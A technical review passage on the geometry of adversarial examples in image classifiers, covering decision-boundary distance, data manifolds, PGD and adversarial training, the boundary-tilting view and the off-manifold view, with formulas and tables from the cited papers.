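# Where adversarial examples lie: decision boundaries, data manifolds and off-manifold perturbations

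## Decision boundaries, data manifolds and the puzzle of small perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, today usually neural networks, that take the brightness values of an image's pixels and return a label such as "frog" or "truck". A good classifier correctly labels nearly all the images in a test set, none of which were used to train it. Yet almost every one of those images can be altered so that it looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it.

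Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks and named it. They produced such a copy for every image they tried, on every network they studied, the largest of which had about a billion parameters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing the pixels by about 0.06 on average, in a pattern computed for the network, reduced accuracy to 0%. Much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits hardly readable for a person but left accuracy at 51%.

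Newer networks behave the same way. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50, a standard network design, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The network classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 51% when an attacker may change each image by a Euclidean length of 0.1, to 1.9% at 0.25 and to 0% at 0.5. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.25 moves each value by 0.0045, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

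Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, trained a network on each and attacked the images. Wherever an attack succeeded, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, with lengths of one, two, five and ten times that of the attack. Even the longest usually did not change the predicted label. They call this the paradox of apparent stability. Adding random noise to the training images lowered accuracy considerably and left the networks about as vulnerable as before.

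An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. Almost every real image lies near a decision boundary, a surface where the network's classification changes. A small step in the right direction reaches this boundary, but random steps seldom do. Geometric accounts of adversarial examples try to explain why the boundary lies where it does.

### The decision boundary and the distance to it

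A classifier computes a score for each class, $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, and answers with the class whose score is highest. For two classes i and j, let

$$F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x).$$

F is positive where class i scores higher than class j and negative where it scores lower. The boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where F(x) = 0. The classifier's decision boundary consists of the parts of these pairwise boundaries where the two tied scores are also the highest. One equation removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary is generally a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, as Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) set out for neural networks in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*. For CIFAR-10, it has 3,071 dimensions.

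The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. Nobody has a workable exact formula for it in a deep network, but a first-order estimate follows from treating F as a straight-line function near x. For a small change r,

$$F(x+r) \approx F(x) + \nabla F(x) \cdot r,$$

where the gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast F changes with each pixel value. The changed input lies on the boundary when the right-hand side is zero, that is, when ∇F(x) · r = −F(x). A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so r must be at least |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖ long. A step straight down the gradient (or up it, if F is negative) is exactly that long and no longer. Hence

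$$\text{boundary distance} \approx \frac{|F(x)|}{\lVert \nabla F(x) \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the winning class's lead, and the denominator is the length of that lead's gradient, which measures how steeply the lead changes. A lead of 6 with a gradient of length 20 gives a distance of 0.3. A network can therefore be very confident about an image that lies close to the boundary if the network's scores change steeply.

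The formula is exact for linear scores. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned it into an attack on networks. The attack applies the formula to every rival class, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, a network for the ImageNet photograph collection, the perturbation's length averaged 0.19% of the image's. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route, and neither are practical attacks in general, so Burfitt and colleagues treat the length of a successful perturbation as an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

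How well the straight-line estimate holds depends partly on how much the boundary bends. Slicing the boundary at a point with a plane that contains the direction perpendicular to it gives a curve, whose curvature there is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. This curvature varies with the angle of the plane. The principal curvatures are its values along the directions of greatest and least bending and, in higher dimensions, along the further perpendicular directions between them. For an n-dimensional input, there are n − 1 principal curvatures. They are all zero for a flat boundary and all 1/R for a sphere of radius R. In the sign convention that Paiton and colleagues follow, positive curvature means that the boundary bends in towards the input. The related term "local linearity" describes how closely a network's output or loss follows its straight-line approximation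 near an input.

### The data manifold

Most points in pixel space are not pictures of anything. An image made of 3,072 random values would look like static. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) state the usual assumption that realistic data lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They attribute this to physical constraints. For instance, photographs of one object vary with the lighting and camera position, which a handful of numbers can describe.

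A flat sheet of paper hanging in a room illustrates the terms. The room has three dimensions (the ambient dimension, n) and the sheet has two (the intrinsic dimension, k). The difference, here one, is the sheet's codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off it. Directions along the sheet are tangent to it, and the direction perpendicular to it is normal. Any small movement splits into a tangent part and a normal part, whose squared lengths add up to the squared length of the movement. If the sheet is curved, tangent and normal are defined at each point relative to the tangent space, the flat plane that touches the sheet there. An on-manifold perturbation keeps an image on the data manifold, while an off-manifold perturbation has a component normal to it, and a purely off-manifold one is entirely normal.

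Suppose that every photograph of a cat or a dog lies on the sheet, with cats to the left and dogs to the right. The decision boundary is a second surface in the room and cuts the sheet along some curve. Test accuracy depends only on where that curve runs, but the boundary distance depends on the whole boundary, including the parts in front of and behind the sheet, where there are no photographs.

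Real image spaces have much higher codimension than this. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes. For a given shape, four factors (scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position) determine all 4,096 pixels, so the intrinsic dimension is 4 and the codimension is 4,092. For real photographs, nobody knows the full list of factors or the manifold, so any claim that an attack leaves the manifold rests on an estimate.

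### Attacks and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and it looks for the worst input within a set size limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

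Each step changes every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π then moves the image back within the limit if the step took it outside. This version limits the largest change to any one pixel value. With a Euclidean limit, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the image. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which the researchers took as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

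Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At every step PGD looks for the worst perturbation δ of each training image, and the network's parameters θ then change so as to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

with y the correct label. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a size limit. A better attack can only lower the figure. The first CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way reached 46%, which is now a historical number. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps 65% at a Euclidean length of 0.5, where its ordinary twin keeps nothing, and pays for it with a drop from 95% to 91% on unaltered images.

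### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

If the decision boundary is flat, a short calculation gives the distance an input must move to reach it in a direction chosen without knowing where the boundary is. Let d be the distance from the input to the boundary, and let w be the unit vector pointing straight at it. Moving a distance t along another unit vector v brings the input closer to the boundary by only t(w · v), so the input reaches it when t = d / (w · v). An attacker restricted to a k-dimensional subspace does best to move along the projection of w onto that subspace. If the projection has length s, the attacker needs a perturbation of length d / s.

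For a random subspace the typical length of the shadow follows from symmetry. The squares of the n coordinates of w add up to 1. With randomly turned axes no coordinate has an advantage over the others, so each square averages 1/n, and k of them average k/n together. The shadow is about √(k/n) long, and the distance grows to about

$$d\,\sqrt{n/k}.$$

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this with explicit bounds and extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature. They also tested it on real networks, using 1,000 random images per network. The table gives the prediction for a CIFAR-10 image 0.3 from the decision boundary. The last column gives the average ratio of measured to predicted distance for LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network.

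| Share of dimensions open to the attacker | k | √(n/k) | Predicted distance | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 3,072 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 768 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.01 ± 0.03 |
| 1/16 | 192 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.02 ± 0.07 |
| 1/100 | 31 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| one direction | 1 | 55 | 17 | – |

The last row covers random noise. Noise of length 17 shifts each pixel value by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks like heavy static, while the attack of length 0.3 shifts it by about 0.005. The figure of 17 is a typical scale rather than a sharp threshold, because the share of the noise that points toward the boundary varies a great deal from draw to draw. Even at that length, noise would cross a flat boundary only about one time in six. The largest noise that Sutton and colleagues tried was ten times the length of the shortest attack, and it would cross a flat boundary roughly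 once in 70 million draws. They did see occasional successes, so either their attacks missed the shortest route on some images or the boundary there is not quite flat.

The same arithmetic explains why a decision boundary can look far from an image in one picture and close to it in another. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows flat slices through pixel space around a single image. The boundary is far from the image in a slice along two random directions, but right beside it in a slice that contains an adversarial direction.

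Sutton and colleagues also built a toy model in which a classifier with a flat boundary is accurate and resistant to random noise, yet extremely vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, and the boundary runs midway between them. In three dimensions the balls overlap almost completely, so the classifier is nearly useless. In 10,000 dimensions almost all of each ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre, about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side, so the classifier errs on at most about two points in a million. A perturbation of little more than 0.05 straight towards the boundary still changes the classification of almost any point, but as the dimension grows, random perturbations fifty times as long almost never do. The model assumes a small gap between the classes. Pictures of cats and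 dogs are not that close together, and a network that separates them could in principle keep its boundary much farther from both.

Claims about the data manifold should also be compared with this baseline. Suppose the manifold had 31 dimensions around some image. An attacker restricted to those dimensions would need a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker would, even if the boundary were unrelated to the manifold, because restriction to 31 random directions has the same effect. An attacker who had to avoid those 31 dimensions but could use the other 3,041 would need a perturbation only about half a percent longer. Chance alone therefore predicts long on-manifold perturbations and short off-manifold ones, and evidence for a special relation between boundary and manifold has to show lengths that differ from these predictions.

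### The first guess: rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered the first geometric explanation in 2013, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that the network represents, rather than in the data manifold. Random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit one of these pockets. They would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but dense like the rational numbers, so that one lies near virtually every test image.

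Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the comparison with a classifier that should tell positive numbers from negative ones, but gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any test on numbers drawn this way. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and each of these is an adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training would produce such a strange rule and how the pockets of adversarial examples would form. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high nonlinearity of deep networks. The comparison also cannot hold literally, because a network's scores vary continuously, so a clear misclassification always has a small region of further misclassifications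 around it.

The original paper by Szegedy and colleagues also contains evidence against isolated pockets. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations computed for the first network, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused the second to misclassify 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. If pockets were accidents of a single training run, two runs on different data should not produce them in the same places. Paiton and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence against isolated pockets, because they show that the boundary is close in many directions at once.

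*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, the reverse of the nonlinearity explanation. Goodfellow and Szegedy had also co-written the 2013 paper. A linear score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so thousands of changes that are each too small to see make a large difference when they all push the score in the same direction. Random changes push it in both directions and mostly cancel.

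## The view that the boundary is tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agreed with Goodfellow and colleagues that a classifier with a flat boundary can have adversarial examples, but denied that linearity and high dimension are enough to produce them. In their view, adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, which can happen without making the classifier less accurate. On the hanging sheet of cat and dog photographs, the boundary still crosses the sheet along the right curve, but it tilts so far that it is almost parallel to the sheet. A photograph far from the curve is then a long way from the boundary along the sheet, but a short step off the sheet reaches it.

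### The case against linearity alone

In the linear argument, changing each of n pixel values by ε can shift a score w · x by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the relative change stays constant. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, one on the original 28 × 28 images and one on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

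Enlarged digits are a favourable case for this reply, however, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. The evidence for a 3 or a 7 therefore adds up over the extra pixels just as the perturbation does. Where pixels vary independently, a score typically grows only in proportion to √n, so the reply weakens the linear argument less.

Their second objection is a counterexample. Two classes of 100 × 100 images both have random static in the left half, but the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class makes no errors on new images. Its weights are near zero on the left and roughly equal on the right, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary turns the right half grey. A person would also place the resulting image between the classes. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though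 it is linear and has 10,000 input dimensions.

Linearity also fails to explain why adversarial perturbations look different for different classifiers. Those that fool linear MNIST classifiers are visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, or the reverse, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet resemble fine-grained noise and are invisible in the photographs they alter.

### Deviation angle and adversarial strength

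The mathematical analysis covers linear classifiers only. Let I and J be two classes with mean images i and j, and let the boundary have unit weight vector c and offset c₀, so that c · x + c₀ is the signed distance of x from the boundary. The mirror image of x,

$$m(x) = x - 2\,(c \cdot x + c_0)\,c,$$

lies equally far away on the other side, so the classifier assigns it to the other class with the same confidence. By Tanay and Griffin's definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples exactly when reflection turns each class into the other: m(I) = J and m(J) = I. The black-and-white toy classes meet this condition. Real classes hardly ever will, since every reflected 3 would have to be a genuine 7.

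Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. Its boundary runs midway between i and j, at right angles to the line joining them, and no other boundary reflects one mean onto the other. Any classifier that meets the strict condition must therefore be this one, although it often fails the condition too. The deviation angle δ is the angle between c and the direction from i to j. Adversarial strength is

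$$s = \arctan\frac{\lVert j - m(i) \rVert}{\lVert i - m(i) \rVert}.$$

The strength is zero when the reflection of i lands on j, and it approaches 90° as i approaches its own reflection. If the means are 2a apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, the numerator is 2a sin δ and the denominator is 2a cos δ, so the strength equals the deviation angle δ. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, restated this as a distance. When the classes are equally large, the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified images, is half the distance between the means times cos δ.

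### A tilt that costs no accuracy

Suppose two classes in the plane have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no variance in the second coordinate, and that the first coordinate is positive for every point in the first class and negative for every point in the second. A linear classifier with unit weight vector (cos t, sin t) and a boundary through the origin gives the point (x₁, 0) the score x₁ cos t. For any t below 90°, this score has the same sign as x₁, so the classifier gets every point right. But the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is cos t.

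| Tilt t | Boundary distance of (1, 0) | Distance along the data line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 1 | 57 |

At 89°, the shortest perturbation is roughly (−0.0003, −0.017), which is almost entirely off-manifold. In two dimensions, a randomly oriented boundary would typically give a ratio of about √2 between the on-manifold distance and the shortest distance, so a strong tilt predicts a much larger gap than expected by chance.

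Real data usually have a little variance in every direction, and then tilting costs a little accuracy at most. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, with variance v along the direction of the tilt and V across it, a tilt from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classification of a share

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{v/V}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{v/V}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

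of the points. If v is a millionth of V, going from 9° to 81° affects only 0.2% of them. When the tilt is at right angles to the line between the means, it also cuts their boundary distance to about a sixth.

Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by whether the tilt behind them improves accuracy. Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself. A linear boundary usually has to tilt somewhat to be more accurate than that classifier, and type 1 examples result from this tilt. Type 2 examples affect boundaries that tilt further than the best achievable accuracy requires.

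### Why training would tilt the boundary

Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data. They tested this with support vector machines, linear classifiers that try to leave the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training points. Regularisation limits overfitting, here through a setting that lets the classifier leave some training points on the wrong side of the boundary.

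In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure static, which no classifier can label better than chance, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. With regularisation, the deviation angle was 3° and the training error was 2.2%. Without it, the classifier labelled all the training images correctly, including the static, by tilting its boundary 87°. At that angle, the class means are 5% as far from the boundary as they would be with no tilt. The perturbations became faint and noise-like, as they are for GoogLeNet, although the classifier was linear.

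For classifiers separating 3s from 7s, weakening the regularisation over seven settings increased the deviation angle from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at intermediate settings. At the weak end, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. They never shifted to directions with no variance, because weights there cannot help to fit any training point. The two-dimensional example shows that a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy, but weak regularisation tilts it only along directions with some variance.

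One of Tanay and Griffin's results is hard to reconcile with the overfitting explanation, because it shows that an extreme tilt can go with better accuracy on new data. They rescaled the data before training, either pixel by pixel or by PCA whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, and then chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. Test error fell to 1.2% with pixel-by-pixel rescaling and 1.5% with whitening, but the deviation angles, measured in the original pixel space, were 86° and about 90°. After whitening, a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to move a digit to its mirror image. Tanay and Griffin concluded that regularisation prevents strong tilting only if it acts on ordinary pixel distances.

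### From linear classifiers to networks

Part of the linear analysis carries over to neural networks, because a network's score is roughly linear near any one image, with its gradient in place of the weight vector. Tanay and Griffin used this in 2018 to argue for weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The loss penalises practically only misclassified images when the weights are large, but also favours a boundary farther from correctly classified images when they are small. When they trained LeNet on MNIST, strong weight decay gave a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weak decay. It also made the perturbations needed to fool the network larger and more meaningful to a person, in a test on one image of each digit.

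The single deviation angle cannot describe a network's curved boundary, because the boundary's direction changes from point to point. The nearest-centroid classifier is also a poor reference for photographs, since averaging the images of cats or of dogs produces a blur. For a network, it is more useful to ask how its gradient is oriented relative to the data manifold.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a network's decision boundary can be tilted on purpose. They made the linear layers of trained networks more sensitive to low-variance components of the data, which created vulnerabilities without affecting test performance. This does not show whether ordinary training also tilts the boundary.

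Weight decay has not solved the problem in larger networks. Tanay and Griffin reported that it seems to help less as models become more nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried a related penalty on the first layer of an MNIST network. At one strength, training stalled with over 5% error on the training set, and weaker penalties did not help. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing weight decay from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so weight decay helps, but most of the robustness has other sources.

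### Whether overfitting is the right diagnosis

Tanay and Griffin hypothesised, mainly from how the perturbations look, that the adversarial examples of deep networks are of type 2. A network that is right on 95% of new photographs is not overfitted in the usual sense, but type 2 requires only that an equally accurate and less tilted classifier exists. It is uncertain whether one exists for photographs. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that some of an ordinary network's sensitivity may improve its accuracy, as in type 1. Paiton and colleagues found that boundary distance depends much more on the training method than on test accuracy. If overfitting set the distance, networks that generalise better should have boundaries farther away. Paiton and colleagues leave the link between adversarial directions, curvature and overfitting to future work.

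Networks trained on different images share adversarial examples, which is evidence against overfitting as well as against isolated pockets. *Lecture 16*, a student's notes on a talk by Goodfellow, reports that he thought the effect looked more like underfitting. A defender of tilting could answer that the low-variance directions are a property of the data, so the boundaries of different networks may well tilt along the same ones. That would explain why the networks share directions, but not why overfitting to different images should tilt their boundaries the same way along them.

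Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue nearly the opposite, that a classifier learns too little along low-variance directions during training. They illustrate this with a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, so a perfect classifier also needs a low-variance feature, the presence of a beak. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, which slows learning along the low-variance one. For linear models, they prove that the number of steps needed grows with the ratio of the two variances. A classifier can therefore reach a very low loss long before its boundary has moved to a safe distance from the data.

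If this account is right, longer ordinary training should make networks more robust, whereas overfitting would be expected to make them less robust. In experiments on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, Haldar and colleagues found that robustness kept rising during very long training, while test accuracy on MNIST and the clothing images stayed flat. On CIFAR-10 the network reached about 60% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, where ordinary networks usually score 0%. That figure may overstate the network's robustness, because PGD was the only attack used and a network with almost zero loss may leave it hardly any gradient to follow. The attack can then fail even though the boundary is still close. The gain also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales signals between layers.

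### Whether adversarial training removes the tilt

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, and that the shortest path across the boundary then leads towards the other class instead of off the data manifold. To test the second part, they trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct images, and estimated each image's distance from the manifold by its distance from its reconstruction. On MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made against adversarially trained networks lay closer to this estimated manifold than those made against ordinary networks. Stronger attacks during training brought them closer still.

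These measurements support the conjecture only indirectly, because they give the distance from the manifold, not the boundary's angle. The attacks could also change an image by a length of up to 12, with pixel values from −1 to 1, which is far more than an invisible perturbation.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) came closer to measuring the tilt. They estimated the tangent space at CIFAR-10 images with a similar compressing network, then compared how much a classifier's output changed under random noise of a fixed size along the manifold and at right angles to it. The two changes should be about equal if the gradient had no relation to the manifold. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to the off-manifold noise. As robust training was strengthened, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold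 sensitivity stayed roughly constant. On-manifold sensitivity fell only under excessive robust training, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was the same for three training methods, including adversarial training.

Their informal explanation is that a network must be sensitive to changes along the data manifold to tell the classes apart, so the ordinary loss counteracts a penalty on sensitivity in those directions but not in directions off the manifold. They have no rigorous theory of why robust training works this way.

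In a two-dimensional toy problem, Kim and colleagues trained a small network to separate two elongated clouds of points and looked directly at its boundary, which tilted along the direction in which the clouds were thin. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and training with stronger attacks reduced it more. The ordinary network had 100% test accuracy, so its boundary had tilted without any noisy points to overfit.

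## The view that directions off the data are left unconstrained

A boundary can also run close to the data even when the training data does not require it to. Ordinary training computes the loss only on the training images, so changes to the network's scores away from the data manifold do not affect the loss. The boundary's position there depends on the network's design and its random initial weights. If this is right, vulnerability should grow with codimension, because each extra direction off the manifold is another in which the boundary may happen to be close.

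In real image datasets, many directions lead off the data. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) uses three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10, and gets values between 9 and 32, out of 3,072 dimensions. For MNIST, the estimates are between 13 and 38, out of 784.

### Tubes around the class manifolds

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) made the idea precise. In their framework, each class has its own manifold, and the data manifold is the union of these class manifolds. The tube of radius ε around a class manifold contains every point within distance ε of it. A classifier is robust to all perturbations of length up to ε exactly when it labels every tube correctly. A class manifold may have only 30 dimensions, but its tube has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space,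 so a network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify much of the tube.

The best possible boundary is called the decision axis, the set of points where two or more class manifolds tie for nearest. It extends the maximum-margin boundary of a support vector machine to curved classes. Let ρ be the smallest distance from the data manifold to this axis. If ε is less than ρ, the tubes of radius ε around different classes do not touch, and a classifier that follows the decision axis labels every point in them correctly.

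Adversarial training attacks the training images, so at best it makes the network correct in balls of radius ε around them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a limit on how much of the tube these balls can cover. It holds for N training points on a k-dimensional manifold of finite volume V, provided that ε is small enough for points in the tube to have a single nearest point on the manifold. The share covered is at most

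$$\frac{N\varepsilon^k}{V}\cdot\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{2}+1\right)} \;\approx\; \frac{N\varepsilon^k}{V}\left(\frac{2\pi}{n-k}\right)^{k/2},$$

where Γ is the extension of the factorial to fractions. For a fixed number of training points, this goes to zero as the codimension n − k grows.

By Pythagoras' theorem, a point at height h above a flat manifold lies in the ε-ball around a training point only if the training point is within √(ε² − h²) of the spot directly below. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, where h is almost ε, so most points in the tube lie in a training point's ball only if that training point is almost directly below them.

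One of their test problems, PLANES, has two parallel 20 × 20 squares a distance of 2 apart, so ρ is 1. A grid of 450 training points is enough to put every point of the squares within distance 1 of a training point. The formula gives these limits on the share of the radius-1 tube that the balls cover:

| Codimension | 450 training points | 6,498 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
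| 10 | 29% | no limit |
| 100 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10% |

### Adversarial training against nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. If a class manifold is flat, a step of length h at right angles to it adds h² to the squared distance from every training point on it, so the closest of those points stays the same. The step can therefore change the label only if a training point from another class becomes closer than that point.

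Suppose that every point on the manifold is within δ of a training point of its own class. A point in the tube is then at most ε + δ from a training point of the right class, and at least 2ρ − ε from any other class. Nearest-neighbour classification is therefore correct in the whole tube if δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε). A learning method guaranteed only to be correct within distance ρ of its training points needs ε + δ ≤ ρ, so δ ≤ ρ − ε, which is half the spacing. Both conditions hold for any of the usual norms. For two parallel k-dimensional flats under the Euclidean norm, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the second method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points, which is more than 30,000 times as many when k = 30. This factor depends only on the intrinsic dimension, not on the codimension.

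In the PLANES experiment, a network trained against PGD with a limit of 1 still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as codimension grew. Nearest-neighbour classification made no errors. Enlarging the network's training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 points helped, but the network never matched nearest-neighbour classification using 450 points.

The MNIST result is weaker evidence because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell computed the pixel changes against an adversarially trained network. Changes of up to 0.5 reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours kept 78%. When they attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, it failed on the resulting images and the network did not.

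The theorems also allow a learner to do anything outside its training balls, but real networks do better. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies most test images under attacks of length 0.5. Few test images lie within 0.5 of a training image, since that would require matching it to about 0.009 per pixel value. Most of the network's robustness must therefore extend beyond the balls.

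### Do the perturbations point off the manifold?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's other test problem, CIRCLES, consists of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. With ordinary training, robustness fell steadily as codimension rose. They also measured the angle between each adversarial perturbation and the normal space, which contains all directions perpendicular to the circle at that point. The last column below gives the share that randomly chosen directions would reach.

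| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

In high codimension, almost every direction is nearly normal to a circle, so the last two rows are not evidence of a special relation between the boundary and the manifold. The alignment in the first two rows is far stronger than chance would produce. But the normal space of a circle also contains the direction straight towards the other circle, so some of these perturbations may just be moving towards the other class.

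### Dependence on the norm

The best boundary also depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this for two concentric spheres with fixed radii. The sphere midway between them is the best boundary against Euclidean perturbations. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any coordinate, the best boundary has a different shape and comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. The Euclidean distance there shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For radii 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, their formula gives a distance of 0.05, compared with 1 for the midway sphere.

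Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this to reinterpret a finding about Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit and fell to 35% accuracy under Euclidean attacks. Other researchers had called the drop overfitting to one norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that the network had learned the boundary it was trained to learn. Since each sphere has codimension 1, the trade-off comes from the ambient dimension and would exist even with very few directions off the data.

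In the same two-sphere example, robustness can require a larger network. A ReLU network, whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, divides the input space into regions and is linear in each one. If its boundary must stay within a distance τ of the midway sphere, where τ is less than a quarter of that sphere's radius, the number of regions must grow exponentially with n.

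### Weights that never receive a gradient

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not establish that ordinary training actually puts the boundary close to the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that it does in a simple case, after experiments behind the dimpled manifold model had suggested that boundaries cling to the data. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

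$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

with the sign of N(x) as its answer. Each w_i is a vector of d weights, where d is the ambient dimension. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The output weights u_i are 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed. Gradient descent, with or without random batches, trains only the w_i. All the data lie on a flat subspace P through the origin, and ℓ is its codimension. There is no restriction on how many data points there are or how they are arranged within P.

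The central step takes one line. The gradient of N(x) with respect to w_i is

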